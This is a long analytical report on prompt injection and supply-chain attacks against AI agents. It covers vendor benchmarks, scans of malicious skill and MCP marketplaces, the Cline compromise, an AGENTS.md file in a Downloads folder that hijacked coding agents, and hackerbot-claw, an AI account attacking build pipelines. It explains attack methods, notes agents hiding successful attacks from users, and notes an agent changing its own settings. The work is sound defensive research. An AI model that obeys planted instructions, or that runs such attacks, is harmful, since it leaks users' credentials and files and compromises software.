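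Anthropic's newer models have probably improved further. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two models' system card, reports that they resist indirect injection better than earlier models.

### Why the companies' numbers can't be ranked

Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's benchmark, and it reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. This figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because the two companies ran different tests. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is 20.0% in Anthropic's system card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used a larger set that included attacks from April. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without any.

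Comparing models within one card is fairer. In Anthropic's card, Opus 5 had the lowest hijacking rate of all the models, and Muse Spark had the lowest of any other company's model, at 16.5%. But Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because the attacks came from a competition in which people had attacked that model, while nobody had tailored the attacks to the other models.

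This affects the Claude results too, because Gray Swan's benchmark replays a fixed collection of attacks, which were chosen for having worked on several models. In the earlier competition, Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of the attacks in a similar collection, yet people who attacked it directly succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios. Those people had thousands of attempts, so the two figures measure different things, but a low success rate for replayed attacks doesn't show that attacks written for the model would fail.

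Different tests can rank the same company's models in opposite orders. On OpenAI's own test, Luna was slightly harder to hijack than Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna, more than twice as often as against Sol.

Grading also affects the measured success rates. The Decoder reported that attackers given 100 attempts on the 2025 benchmark broke Opus 4.5 63% of the time. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5 without reasoning, and explains that Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors. The newer figure also excludes direct injections, which may account for some of the drop.

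The companies sometimes report different kinds of numbers. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's 31.5% for browsers with OpenAI's 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The first was a failure rate against skilled attackers, and the second was the defender's success rate against known attacks on connectors. Anthropic's number looked worse mainly because its test was harder, so a buyer who chose the company with the best figure would be rewarding easier tests.

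### The claim that browser injection is solved

When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The article notes that this holds only with auto mode on, and that Opus 5 without safeguards failed in 3.7% of attempts.

The zero is a strong result because skilled people wrote the attacks and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always saw them. Two months earlier, the same attacks had succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

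The result also covers only 129 scenarios. Although none were broken, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be 2% or 3%. Failures cluster by scenario, so ten attempts at one scenario provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would therefore give an upper limit that is much too low.

More importantly, the card doesn't say whether the red-teamers could study auto mode and rewrite their attacks to get past it. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks and broke several defences that had stopped every fixed attack. Anthropic's two layers should be harder to beat than one, because an attack has to look harmless as input and then cause an action that also looks harmless. But an attacker can try to do both by asking for a routine step. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which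 outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

The test also covers only one way into a browser agent. The forged click in Claude for Chrome involved no injected text, so a probe for injections would not have detected it. Mistakes in the harness can also undo a model's resistance. In January 2026, PromptArmor hid an injection in a document that a user might add to a folder connected to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. VentureBeat reports that the agent then sent the user's private files to the attacker through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox allowed. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

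Before Opus 5, the companies themselves were cautious. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.5 that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (eWeek, 2025) reports that OpenAI expected prompt injection to persist. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. These statements predate the zero result, so they can't refute it. But auto mode doesn't give the model a firm boundary between instructions and data, so the NCSC's doubts about a complete fix still apply.

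The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "solved", namely that by July 2026 one company's browser agent, with all its safeguards on, could withstand ten attempts by skilled attackers in each situation its developer had thought to test.

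## Scans of tool and skill marketplaces

An attacker can also publish a tool or skill and wait for people to install it. For its *Plug and Pray* report, the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. These included MCP servers, skills, and ordinary packages from npm and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python code.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or imported them. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code on installation or import, and 44% included instructions for the agent to send data out.

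These percentages are shares of the flagged items, not of all 542,207 components. The magazine doesn't report how many items Ox flagged or how it confirmed them, so the percentages can't be used to estimate a user's chance of installing a flagged item. The 0% is less surprising given that a skill is usually a folder that someone copies into place, so it often has no installer in which to hide code.

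### How many skills are malicious

The antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026 and found 25,000 suspicious ones (2.8%) and more than 3,000 malicious ones (about 0.3%). Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the malicious count had risen from about 600 and the suspicious count from about 10,000. The registries were growing too, so the rise doesn't show that a larger share of skills was malicious. Some of the malicious skills used Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows. Security testers also use Mimikatz, so such a skill is hard to judge by its contents alone.

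In an audit published in February, Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and found critical security flaws in about 13%, but human reviewers confirmed only 76 (1.9%) as malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) gives a matching figure of 13.4% for critical flaws and adds that at least eight confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, when the report came out.

The highest estimate is from Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, which researchers uncovered that February, attackers put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. One campaign of that size can greatly change the share of malicious skills on a young marketplace.

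All these companies sell security products, so alarming figures help their business. An academic scan gives more detail about its method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three stages:

1. Software searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or downloading code, and a language model checked the written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
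2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed those 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

On a labelled test set of 300 skills, 99.6% of the method's positive results were correct. To estimate how many attacks it missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks, which suggests about 80 among all the rejected candidates. Another 93.2% of those reviewed contained triggers that didn't fire during the 60-second test. If even a tenth of those triggers were hostile, they would outnumber the confirmed cases. The researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

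The 157 confirmed cases are also less certain than the 99.6% suggests. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the same skills by hand and classed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 either risky without bad intent or impossible to classify. By their count, the malicious share of the collection was about 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues treated the registries' removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation of their findings. But a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported, even if the case against it is weak.

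A second academic scan, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), covered 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged skills and found 82 that looked legitimate but hid a malicious payload. Dividing 82 by 134,934 would understate the rate because they checked only a sample. The paper puts openly offensive tools for security testers in a separate category, which avoids the problem with Mimikatz.

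Other reports count malicious skills without giving a total for comparison. Acronis, another security company, found more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that posed as utilities and installed trojans, cryptocurrency miners and password stealers, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes one family of malicious skills whose install counters totaled more than 1.7 million by August 2026. The marketplace, skills.sh, counts installs rather than people, so someone who installed five of the skills would count five times in Zenity's total.

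The table compares the scans. A dash means that the company's summary or the news report doesn't give the information.

| Scan | Skills examined | Malicious skills found | How the finding was confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Test runs, then two reviewers |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 hidden ones in a sample of flagged skills | Human review |
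| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Human review |
| ESET | 900,000 | Over 3,000 (0.3%) | – |
| Bitdefender | – | About 17% | – |
| Acronis | – | Over 575 | – |
| Zenity Labs | – | One family with 1.7 million displayed installs | Test runs |

### Why a flag is weak evidence

Marketplaces increasingly scan skills automatically and show users the results. *Context Matters* (2026) found that OpenClaw's scanner flagged up to 41.93% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, and that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged 36.20%. On skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19.29%. These rates are far higher than any confirmed rate.

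Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. That would be good performance if malicious skills were common, but they are rare. The share of flags that are correct is

`correct flags = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)`

where `p` is the share of skills that are malicious, `r` is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and `f` is the share of benign skills it flags by mistake. With Liu and colleagues' 0.16% for `p`, only about 2.3% of the flags would be correct, or one in 43. With Snyk's 1.9%, about 22% would be.

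Many false alarms came from scanners judging an action without considering its purpose. For example, one benign skill makes phone calls for the user through an online service. It logs in by sending a secret key to the company that issued the key, and a scanner blocked it for doing so.

Scanners that avoid false alarms can miss most malicious skills. The fixed rules in ClawHub's own engine flagged none of the benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. NVIDIA's scanner has the opposite problem, since it advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has checked on ClawHub. Users who see that warning so often will probably learn to ignore it.

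Scanning with a language model helps a lot, but the model can detect a threat and then dismiss it. Tencent's scanner missed 412 malicious skills over three rounds of tests, each with a different model, and 324 of those misses happened this way.

### Plain language and hidden servers

Unlike a poisoned npm package, a skill can be harmful without containing harmful code. Liu and colleagues found 632 separate problems in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in the main instruction file, which is written in ordinary language, and only 8.5% were in scripts.

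Plain-language instructions often lead to conventional malware, though, by getting the agent to fetch a program that does the damage. The most common technique, with 159 cases, was to download and run external code. Only 100 of the 632 problems were outside the instruction file, so at least 59 of those downloads must have started in that file.

MCP servers are also hard to check because their code can run on the publisher's own machines, where outsiders can't inspect it. Ox reports this for 67% of MCP servers. It could identify the source's owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Of the malicious servers, 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw, so most of these attackers apparently didn't use a rug pull. However, a scan would miss a publisher who changed the code on a private server and left the tool descriptions alone.

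Skills are harder to monitor in use than MCP tools, although they are easier to read in advance. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports Noma Security's argument that defenders can log each MCP tool call and response. A skill's text, however, influences the model's later choices in ways that depend on the conversation, and defenders can't tell from a log which sentence led to which choice. The "one in four" in the article's title refers to servers that create a risk of code execution, not to malicious servers.

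Marketplaces may not check what they list. OX Security reports that nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious test server without review, and that only GitHub's registry blocked it.

### AIR's test skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill advertised as building a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill contained no harmful code. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the file and its GitHub history. The skill's setup section instructs the agent to consult Stitch's online documentation, to trust the documentation over its existing knowledge, to install anything that is missing, and not to give the user technical details.

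Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new and changing tool. The only problem was the documentation link, which led to a website that AIR controlled.

The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR gave the skill a good reputation. The company submitted it to a GitHub collection that had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The collection's maintainers accepted it within a few days, so the skill appeared with the collection's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

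At first the link led to the real Stitch documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that skills.sh uses, all marked the skill as safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have read files or reached a company's internal systems.

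AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way. Nobody else has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. The method is better supported, since Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh three weeks earlier. It concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep changing the payload until it passes. Hoppe found AIR's file still public in September.

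Pinning the package version wouldn't have helped, because the package never changed. Scanning the linked page could have helped only after the switch. A harness could stop the agent from running anything it downloads while following a skill, or run the download in a sandbox with no credentials. But many legitimate skills also install software, so users would have to approve exceptions.

Criminals have made similar switches inside the package itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the attackers Zenity found on skills.sh copied popular skills under similar names. Once the harmless copies had many installs, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills, but anyone who had installed one still has to delete it by hand. Locking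 a skill to the installed version would have protected people who installed a copy before the switch.

### TrojanPony

An attacker can also hide ordinary malware in a skill. In late July 2026 someone uploaded modified copies of popular Claude Code skills to GitHub, many presented as improved versions. Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* reports that the copies worked mostly like the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them. AIR, which investigated the campaign and named it TrojanPony, published its findings in November.

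The copied skill can infect a computer without having to fool a language model. It starts a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. Windows lets the updater load a supporting file from its own folder, where the attackers had put a malicious one. The malicious file makes Microsoft's antivirus software ignore certain folders, then installs a trojan called MopsStealer, which survives a restart and downloads other programs that steal passwords.

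One of the copied skills ran the malware during installation. Such skills existed that same summer, even though Ox's figure for the period was 0%.

By November 26, AIR had counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that this is not the number of victims. Of these repositories, 413 were copies of the fake skills, which stayed online after GitHub deleted the original account. Another 51 concerned a fake PC version of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and three offered fake AI desktop apps. The other 20 were a real developer's projects, which an attacker had altered using a stolen access token.

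On November 29, skills.sh still listed one of the copies as passing all three scanners. The scanners are closed services, so outsiders can't easily tell why they missed it. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) adds that nobody had ever submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. Five of the repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, a number AIR suspects the attackers inflated.

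Conventional precautions would have worked against TrojanPony. Developers could have installed the original skill instead of a copy, and companies could have blocked unknown programs from running on their computers. Neither precaution would have stopped a skill whose only malicious instruction is to send out a file the agent is already allowed to read.

An older operation, FakeGit, expanded into skills in the same way. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. These appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries. Island measured over 14 million downloads across the whole operation, not just the fake skills.

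FakeGit does involve agents in one new way, because they can find the malicious repositories themselves. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT could do this without being given a link when Island asked them to find a skill or server. An agent with permission to install what it finds could then infect its user's computer without a person choosing the package, though the agent might refuse to install the package or ask the user first.

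### Whether attackers use AI to make and promote packages

An ordinary script can run campaigns this large, so their size alone isn't evidence of AI. About 6,600 GitHub profiles created FakeGit's repositories, and bots made 50 of the *Grand Theft Auto* copies in TrojanPony. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of the malicious skills they found to a single publisher that filled in a template with different brand names. Copying a popular skill and adding a malicious file takes even less effort, because the original author has already written a convincing skill.

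The most direct report comes from Straiker, which sells security for agents. It describes malicious skills on ClawHub that emptied cryptocurrency wallets, and says agents promoted them to other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It is unclear from the report whether the attackers ran those agents or had misled other people's.

Acronis's report also covers an investigation it calls BOSSAI, into an operator who connected more than 10 AI models to hacking tools, but that case concerns attacks on other organisations' systems, not writing skills. None of these cases establishes that a model wrote a malicious package. Models could have written some without being detected, because a skill is mostly ordinary prose and a model's prose can be hard to tell from a person's.

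Automating the production of malicious skills would make a scanner's misses more useful to attackers. Even the best scanner in Yang, Ying and colleagues' tests missed 7.0% of malicious skills. Those odds would discourage someone who writes each skill by hand, but someone who could generate a thousand would get about 70 past the scanner if it missed them at the same rate.

Mass-producing malicious skills may also make them easier to recognise. Researchers have built thousands of malicious skills to test scanners, and Yang, Ying and colleagues note that many of them repeat a limited set of attack patterns. Scanners tended to do better on these test skills than on malicious skills from real marketplaces, which were written by many different people. An attacker who generates skills with one model and one prompt could have the same problem as the trained attackers that kept rewording a single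 trick.

An attacker can get around this by testing each draft before publishing it. Four of the scanners that marketplaces use are open source, so anyone can run them in private as often as they like. The most accurate scanner in Yang, Ying and colleagues' study, which no marketplace uses, costs about a tenth of a cent per skill when run with an open model. Checking a thousand drafts with it would cost little more than a dollar, and the attacker could then publish only those that passed.

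## Attacks on agents found in real use

An attacker can also plant instructions where an agent will read them, and researchers have found such instructions outside the laboratory. There is no public evidence that an AI system ran any of the attacks described here, although a model may have written some of the planted instructions.

### Websites that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library. The attacker packed the page with search keywords so that a developer's agent looking up the library would be likely to find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence key as the fix for an error message. The agent could pay by card or send cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet, and would get a fake key.

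The attacker hid the instructions from visitors in a block of text positioned far off the edge of the screen and in the structured data that websites include for search engines. The visible page offered the key to human developers, so the site was also an ordinary scam. Ten GitHub repositories belonging to the same attacker linked to this site and others like it.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed models to treat the fake address as the official one and to rank it first in answers about DeBank.

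The security company Zscaler published these findings in July 2026. It also tested both sites on its own agent, which it ran on 26 models, one at a time. With a payment tool and no spending limit, the agent paid for the fake key when running on four of the models: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fake DeBank site fooled no model that could compare it with the real one. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the site in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

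Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the tests ran in a sandbox with no real money. The attacker's wallet had received payments, all larger than the amount requested on the site. Zscaler suspects these payments came from earlier attacks. The sites were real, but there is no public evidence that anyone's agent paid.

### What large searches of the web found

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common planted instructions are. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials on the subject. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages searched, or about eight pages in a million.

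The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet. The table shows the main aims of all 15,387. One text can have several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim of the planted text | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 55% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
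| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Run a harmful command | 157 | 1% |
| Reveal the system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

How many of these injections count as malicious depends on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class the garbage, promotion, command and secrets rows as offensive, along with a few smaller groups. These make up between 58% and 68% of the total, depending on how much the labels overlap. But they include injections meant to make a scraper return random numbers, which are a nuisance to the scraper's operator but don't steal anything. Only about 1% of the injections tried to run a harmful command or extract secrets.

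In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of the injections themselves, and people posting comments wrote less than 2%. Much of what the search found therefore reflects a dispute between websites and the AI systems that copy from them.

Google also searched Common Crawl and reported similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, harmless guidance on how to summarise a page, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and the one Google published was a site owner's experiment. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a visitor's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

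Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The company gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be small, such as from 25 pages to 33.

### Why the text looks so crude

In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 99% of the injections were open attempts to replace the model's task, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. The most common template was a request for random numbers, which appeared 3,504 times.

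Both searches found crude text partly because they started from stock phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. The texts that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiments looked like ordinary bills and notices, and a web page written that way might contain none of those phrases. The $3 licence key was closer to this style, since buying a key is a normal step in setting up software. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because their search could miss such pages. It also missed most text in other languages and any page that shows its instructions only to agents.

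The texts the researchers did find rarely worked. The researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models with private weights followed it in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models followed it most often, in 8% of runs, when they received a page as plain text, because removing the page's code also removes the signs that the instruction was hidden.

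In six runs, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway. The test measured only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent with tools would have acted on the text.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have started to sell tools for writing injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate four kinds of bait:

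- Emails with white text on a white background.
- PDF files, such as an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement with an added instruction to email out all the user's spreadsheets.
- Calendar invitations with instructions in the meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim had accepted it, and the text asked the agent to delete the instructions afterwards.
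- Web pages and advertisements, with instructions in places such as the written description of an image.

Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the tools experimental and reports no victims. It doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDFs as intended, because of where the tool had put it. The samples also rely on direct orders, which strong models tend to resist. But a customer could write better instructions and still use the tool to hide and deliver them.

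Some criminals had already used injections for a narrower purpose. According to Proofpoint, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* documented a live scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. The text targeted a company's review system rather than a consumer's assistant. Scammers have a reason to attack such systems, since every scam advertisement has to get past them.

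### The Cline compromise

In February 2026 an attack on an agent led to the release of tampered software. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, had set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort new bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The harness put the report's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands on the machine that handled the job.

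The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an outsider could turn this into control of Cline's releases:

1. The attacker files a report whose title includes an instruction to install a certain package.
2. Claude installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.
3. That code tampers with a cache, a store of saved files that several of the project's automated jobs share.
4. The job that publishes new versions of Cline loads the tampered files, and the attacker's code steals its publishing credentials.

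Khan says he reported the flaw on January 1, got no response, and published it on February 9. Cline's developers removed the sorting agent that day. They also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. On February 17, someone used the token that still worked to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed available for about eight hours, and people and automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times.

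Khan denies attacking Cline. He says he tested the method on a copy of the project, and that an unidentified person found his test and used the method on the real project. If so, the attacker didn't need to discover it themselves. There is no sign that they used AI to run the attack.

The sorting agent let the attacker run code inside the project's build system without any special access. The remaining steps were conventional, and ordinary precautions could have stopped them. If the release job hadn't shared a cache with the bug-report job, the attacker couldn't have reached the credentials, and revoking the right token would have made those credentials useless.

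Even the first step has a conventional counterpart. Some projects have pasted a bug report's title directly into a command, which lets a stranger add their own commands. Developers can fix that by passing the title as data, much as a parameterised query does. That fix isn't available when a model has to read the title, but Cline's developers could have limited the agent to adding labels, since an agent that sorts bug reports has little need to install software.

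The tampered version installed the personal agent OpenClaw on users' computers. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the direct harm was probably small, although it has broad powers and users hadn't asked for it. The attacker could have used the same access to distribute a password stealer.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that it had caught an agent following a criminal's instruction file. A customer's coding agent was working in the Downloads folder, where it found an AGENTS.md file that no one remembered putting there. The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines, but it included an instruction to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package from a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

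Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the file targeted OpenAI's Codex. Forever's researchers then ran the file on Codex and wrote a different one for Claude Code. News coverage of the case often mixes the incident with these tests, so the table lists them separately.

| Step | On the customer's machine | In the researchers' tests |
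|---|---|---|
| A file reaches the Downloads folder | Yes, but nobody knows how | A web page saved one there without a click |
| The agent obeys it | Yes, it tried to install the package | Codex did so in over 90% of attempts |
| The malicious package runs | No, Forever's software stopped the agent | Once, in an isolated virtual machine |
| The attacker gets a login token | No report of this | Yes, from Claude Code, using the researchers' own file |

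The security engineer Marc David writes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that, according to Forever, no malicious code ran on the customer's machine. The hijack therefore happened without causing actual harm, though it could have.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* is less precise about how the file arrived. Its summary for managers says that a website can drop such a file on a visitor's computer and that the company caught this on a real machine. The company found the file there but did not observe a website dropping it. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked the researchers' demonstration, which saved a harmless file. The method works, but the customer's file could have arrived another way, such as inside a downloaded project.

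In most of the Codex tests, the researchers replaced the malicious package with one that only opens a calculator. Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. The file's length and dull tone seem to help the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

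Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers used a different attack. Their file described a settings change as a way to connect to a company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. Claude made the change in about half of the tests, and the researchers used a captured token to take over an account. In about a fifth of the tests, they also ran code on the machine within the same session. Nobody has reported criminals using this version of the attack.

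Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its folder's instruction file is working as intended. That is true of the model, but the harness determines which folders are trusted. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. A harness could treat Downloads as an exception, or ask the user before loading an instruction file that came from the web. Browsers on Windows and macOS already label downloaded files, so the harness could often identify them by that label.

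### Exposure and observed harm

Many more agents are exposed to such attacks than are known to have been hijacked. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports that Claude Code started there more than 1,300 times. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so the agent could visit the page that drops the file. But these customers bought a product for monitoring agents, so they probably use agents more than most companies do.

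Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which helps AI agents read the site. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had tested exposure by checking these files on 6,214 domains belonging to large companies, technology firms and defence contractors. On 120 of the domains, about 2%, the files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

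The researchers registered some of those names and put harmless packages there that would contact them when installed. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted them within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent all installed the packages. The error was in the websites' own documentation, and no one had planted an instruction. A criminal who registered the names first could have run code inside those companies.

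By comparison, the observed harm is small. The Cline attacker spread unwanted but legitimate software, Forever stopped the agent in the Downloads folder, and no victim of the payment scam Zscaler described has come forward. Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works well. If that is right, the low number of victims reflects criminals' incentives more than agents' resistance, and it could rise quickly once agents handle more money.

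### Why counts mislead in both directions

Some counts of attacks make the problem look larger than it is. The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an AI-generated entry on Zscaler's findings, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), which describes unauthorised payments and financial losses. Zscaler had shown payments only in its own sandbox, so a count of the database's entries would include a laboratory test as a theft.

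Counting pages can also overstate how many people are planting injections. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, one template that asks the model for a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An agent that works from screenshots or the page's visible text would not read them.

A planted text does nothing until a susceptible agent reads it. If an agent opened pages at random, the chance of a successful injection on each page would be roughly

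`8 in 1,000,000 × 0.6% ≈ 1 in 20 million`

In Khodayari and colleagues' test, the commercial models followed the planted instructions 0.6% of the time, and most of those successes would only spoil a summary. But agents don't open pages at random. The attackers Zscaler described used search keywords to put their pages in front of agents with a particular task, so a single well-placed page could matter more than thousands of pages in the crawl.

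Other counts are too low. Web crawlers can't see private emails, shared documents or calendar invitations, and three of the four tools Proofpoint found produce these. An agent may also hide a successful attack from the user, who then doesn't know to report it. Gemini 2.5 Pro often hid attacks this way in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

The two real hijacks were discovered in ways that wouldn't expose a less conspicuous attack. Cline's attacker published a tampered package where anyone could inspect it, but could have kept the stolen token for later. Forever's software was monitoring the agent and detected a package already known to be malicious. If the file had instead contained an instruction to send one document to an unfamiliar address, the same software might not have stopped the agent.

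## Case reports of AI systems attacking agents and their infrastructure

Ten days after someone released the tampered version of Cline, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the build pipelines of other open-source projects. Its owner described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count 16 pull requests and two issues (bug reports or feature requests) in nine repositories between February 27 and March 2, 2026. They work for Datadog, one of the companies the account attacked.

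### What hackerbot-claw achieved

Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes seven targets. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines.

| Target | What the attacker tampered with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of software | A script that the pipeline runs | Code ran, and the attacker took a token that could change the repository |
| Akri | A script that the pipeline runs | Code ran |
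| Trivy, a security scanner | A step in the build | Code ran, and someone took over the repository |
| A scanner made by Datadog | A file name | Code ran, as Datadog later confirmed |
| A Microsoft project | A branch name | Code probably ran |
| RustPython | A branch name | The attacker's command started but failed |
| ambient-code's platform | The instruction file of an AI reviewer | The reviewer refused |

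Sharma's article gives three different totals for how many of the seven targets had code run in them: five, at least four, and at least six. "At least four" is the safest figure because logs or victims confirm that many. The table suggests that the higher totals also include the Microsoft project, which brings the count to five, and RustPython, which brings it to six if a command that failed halfway counts.

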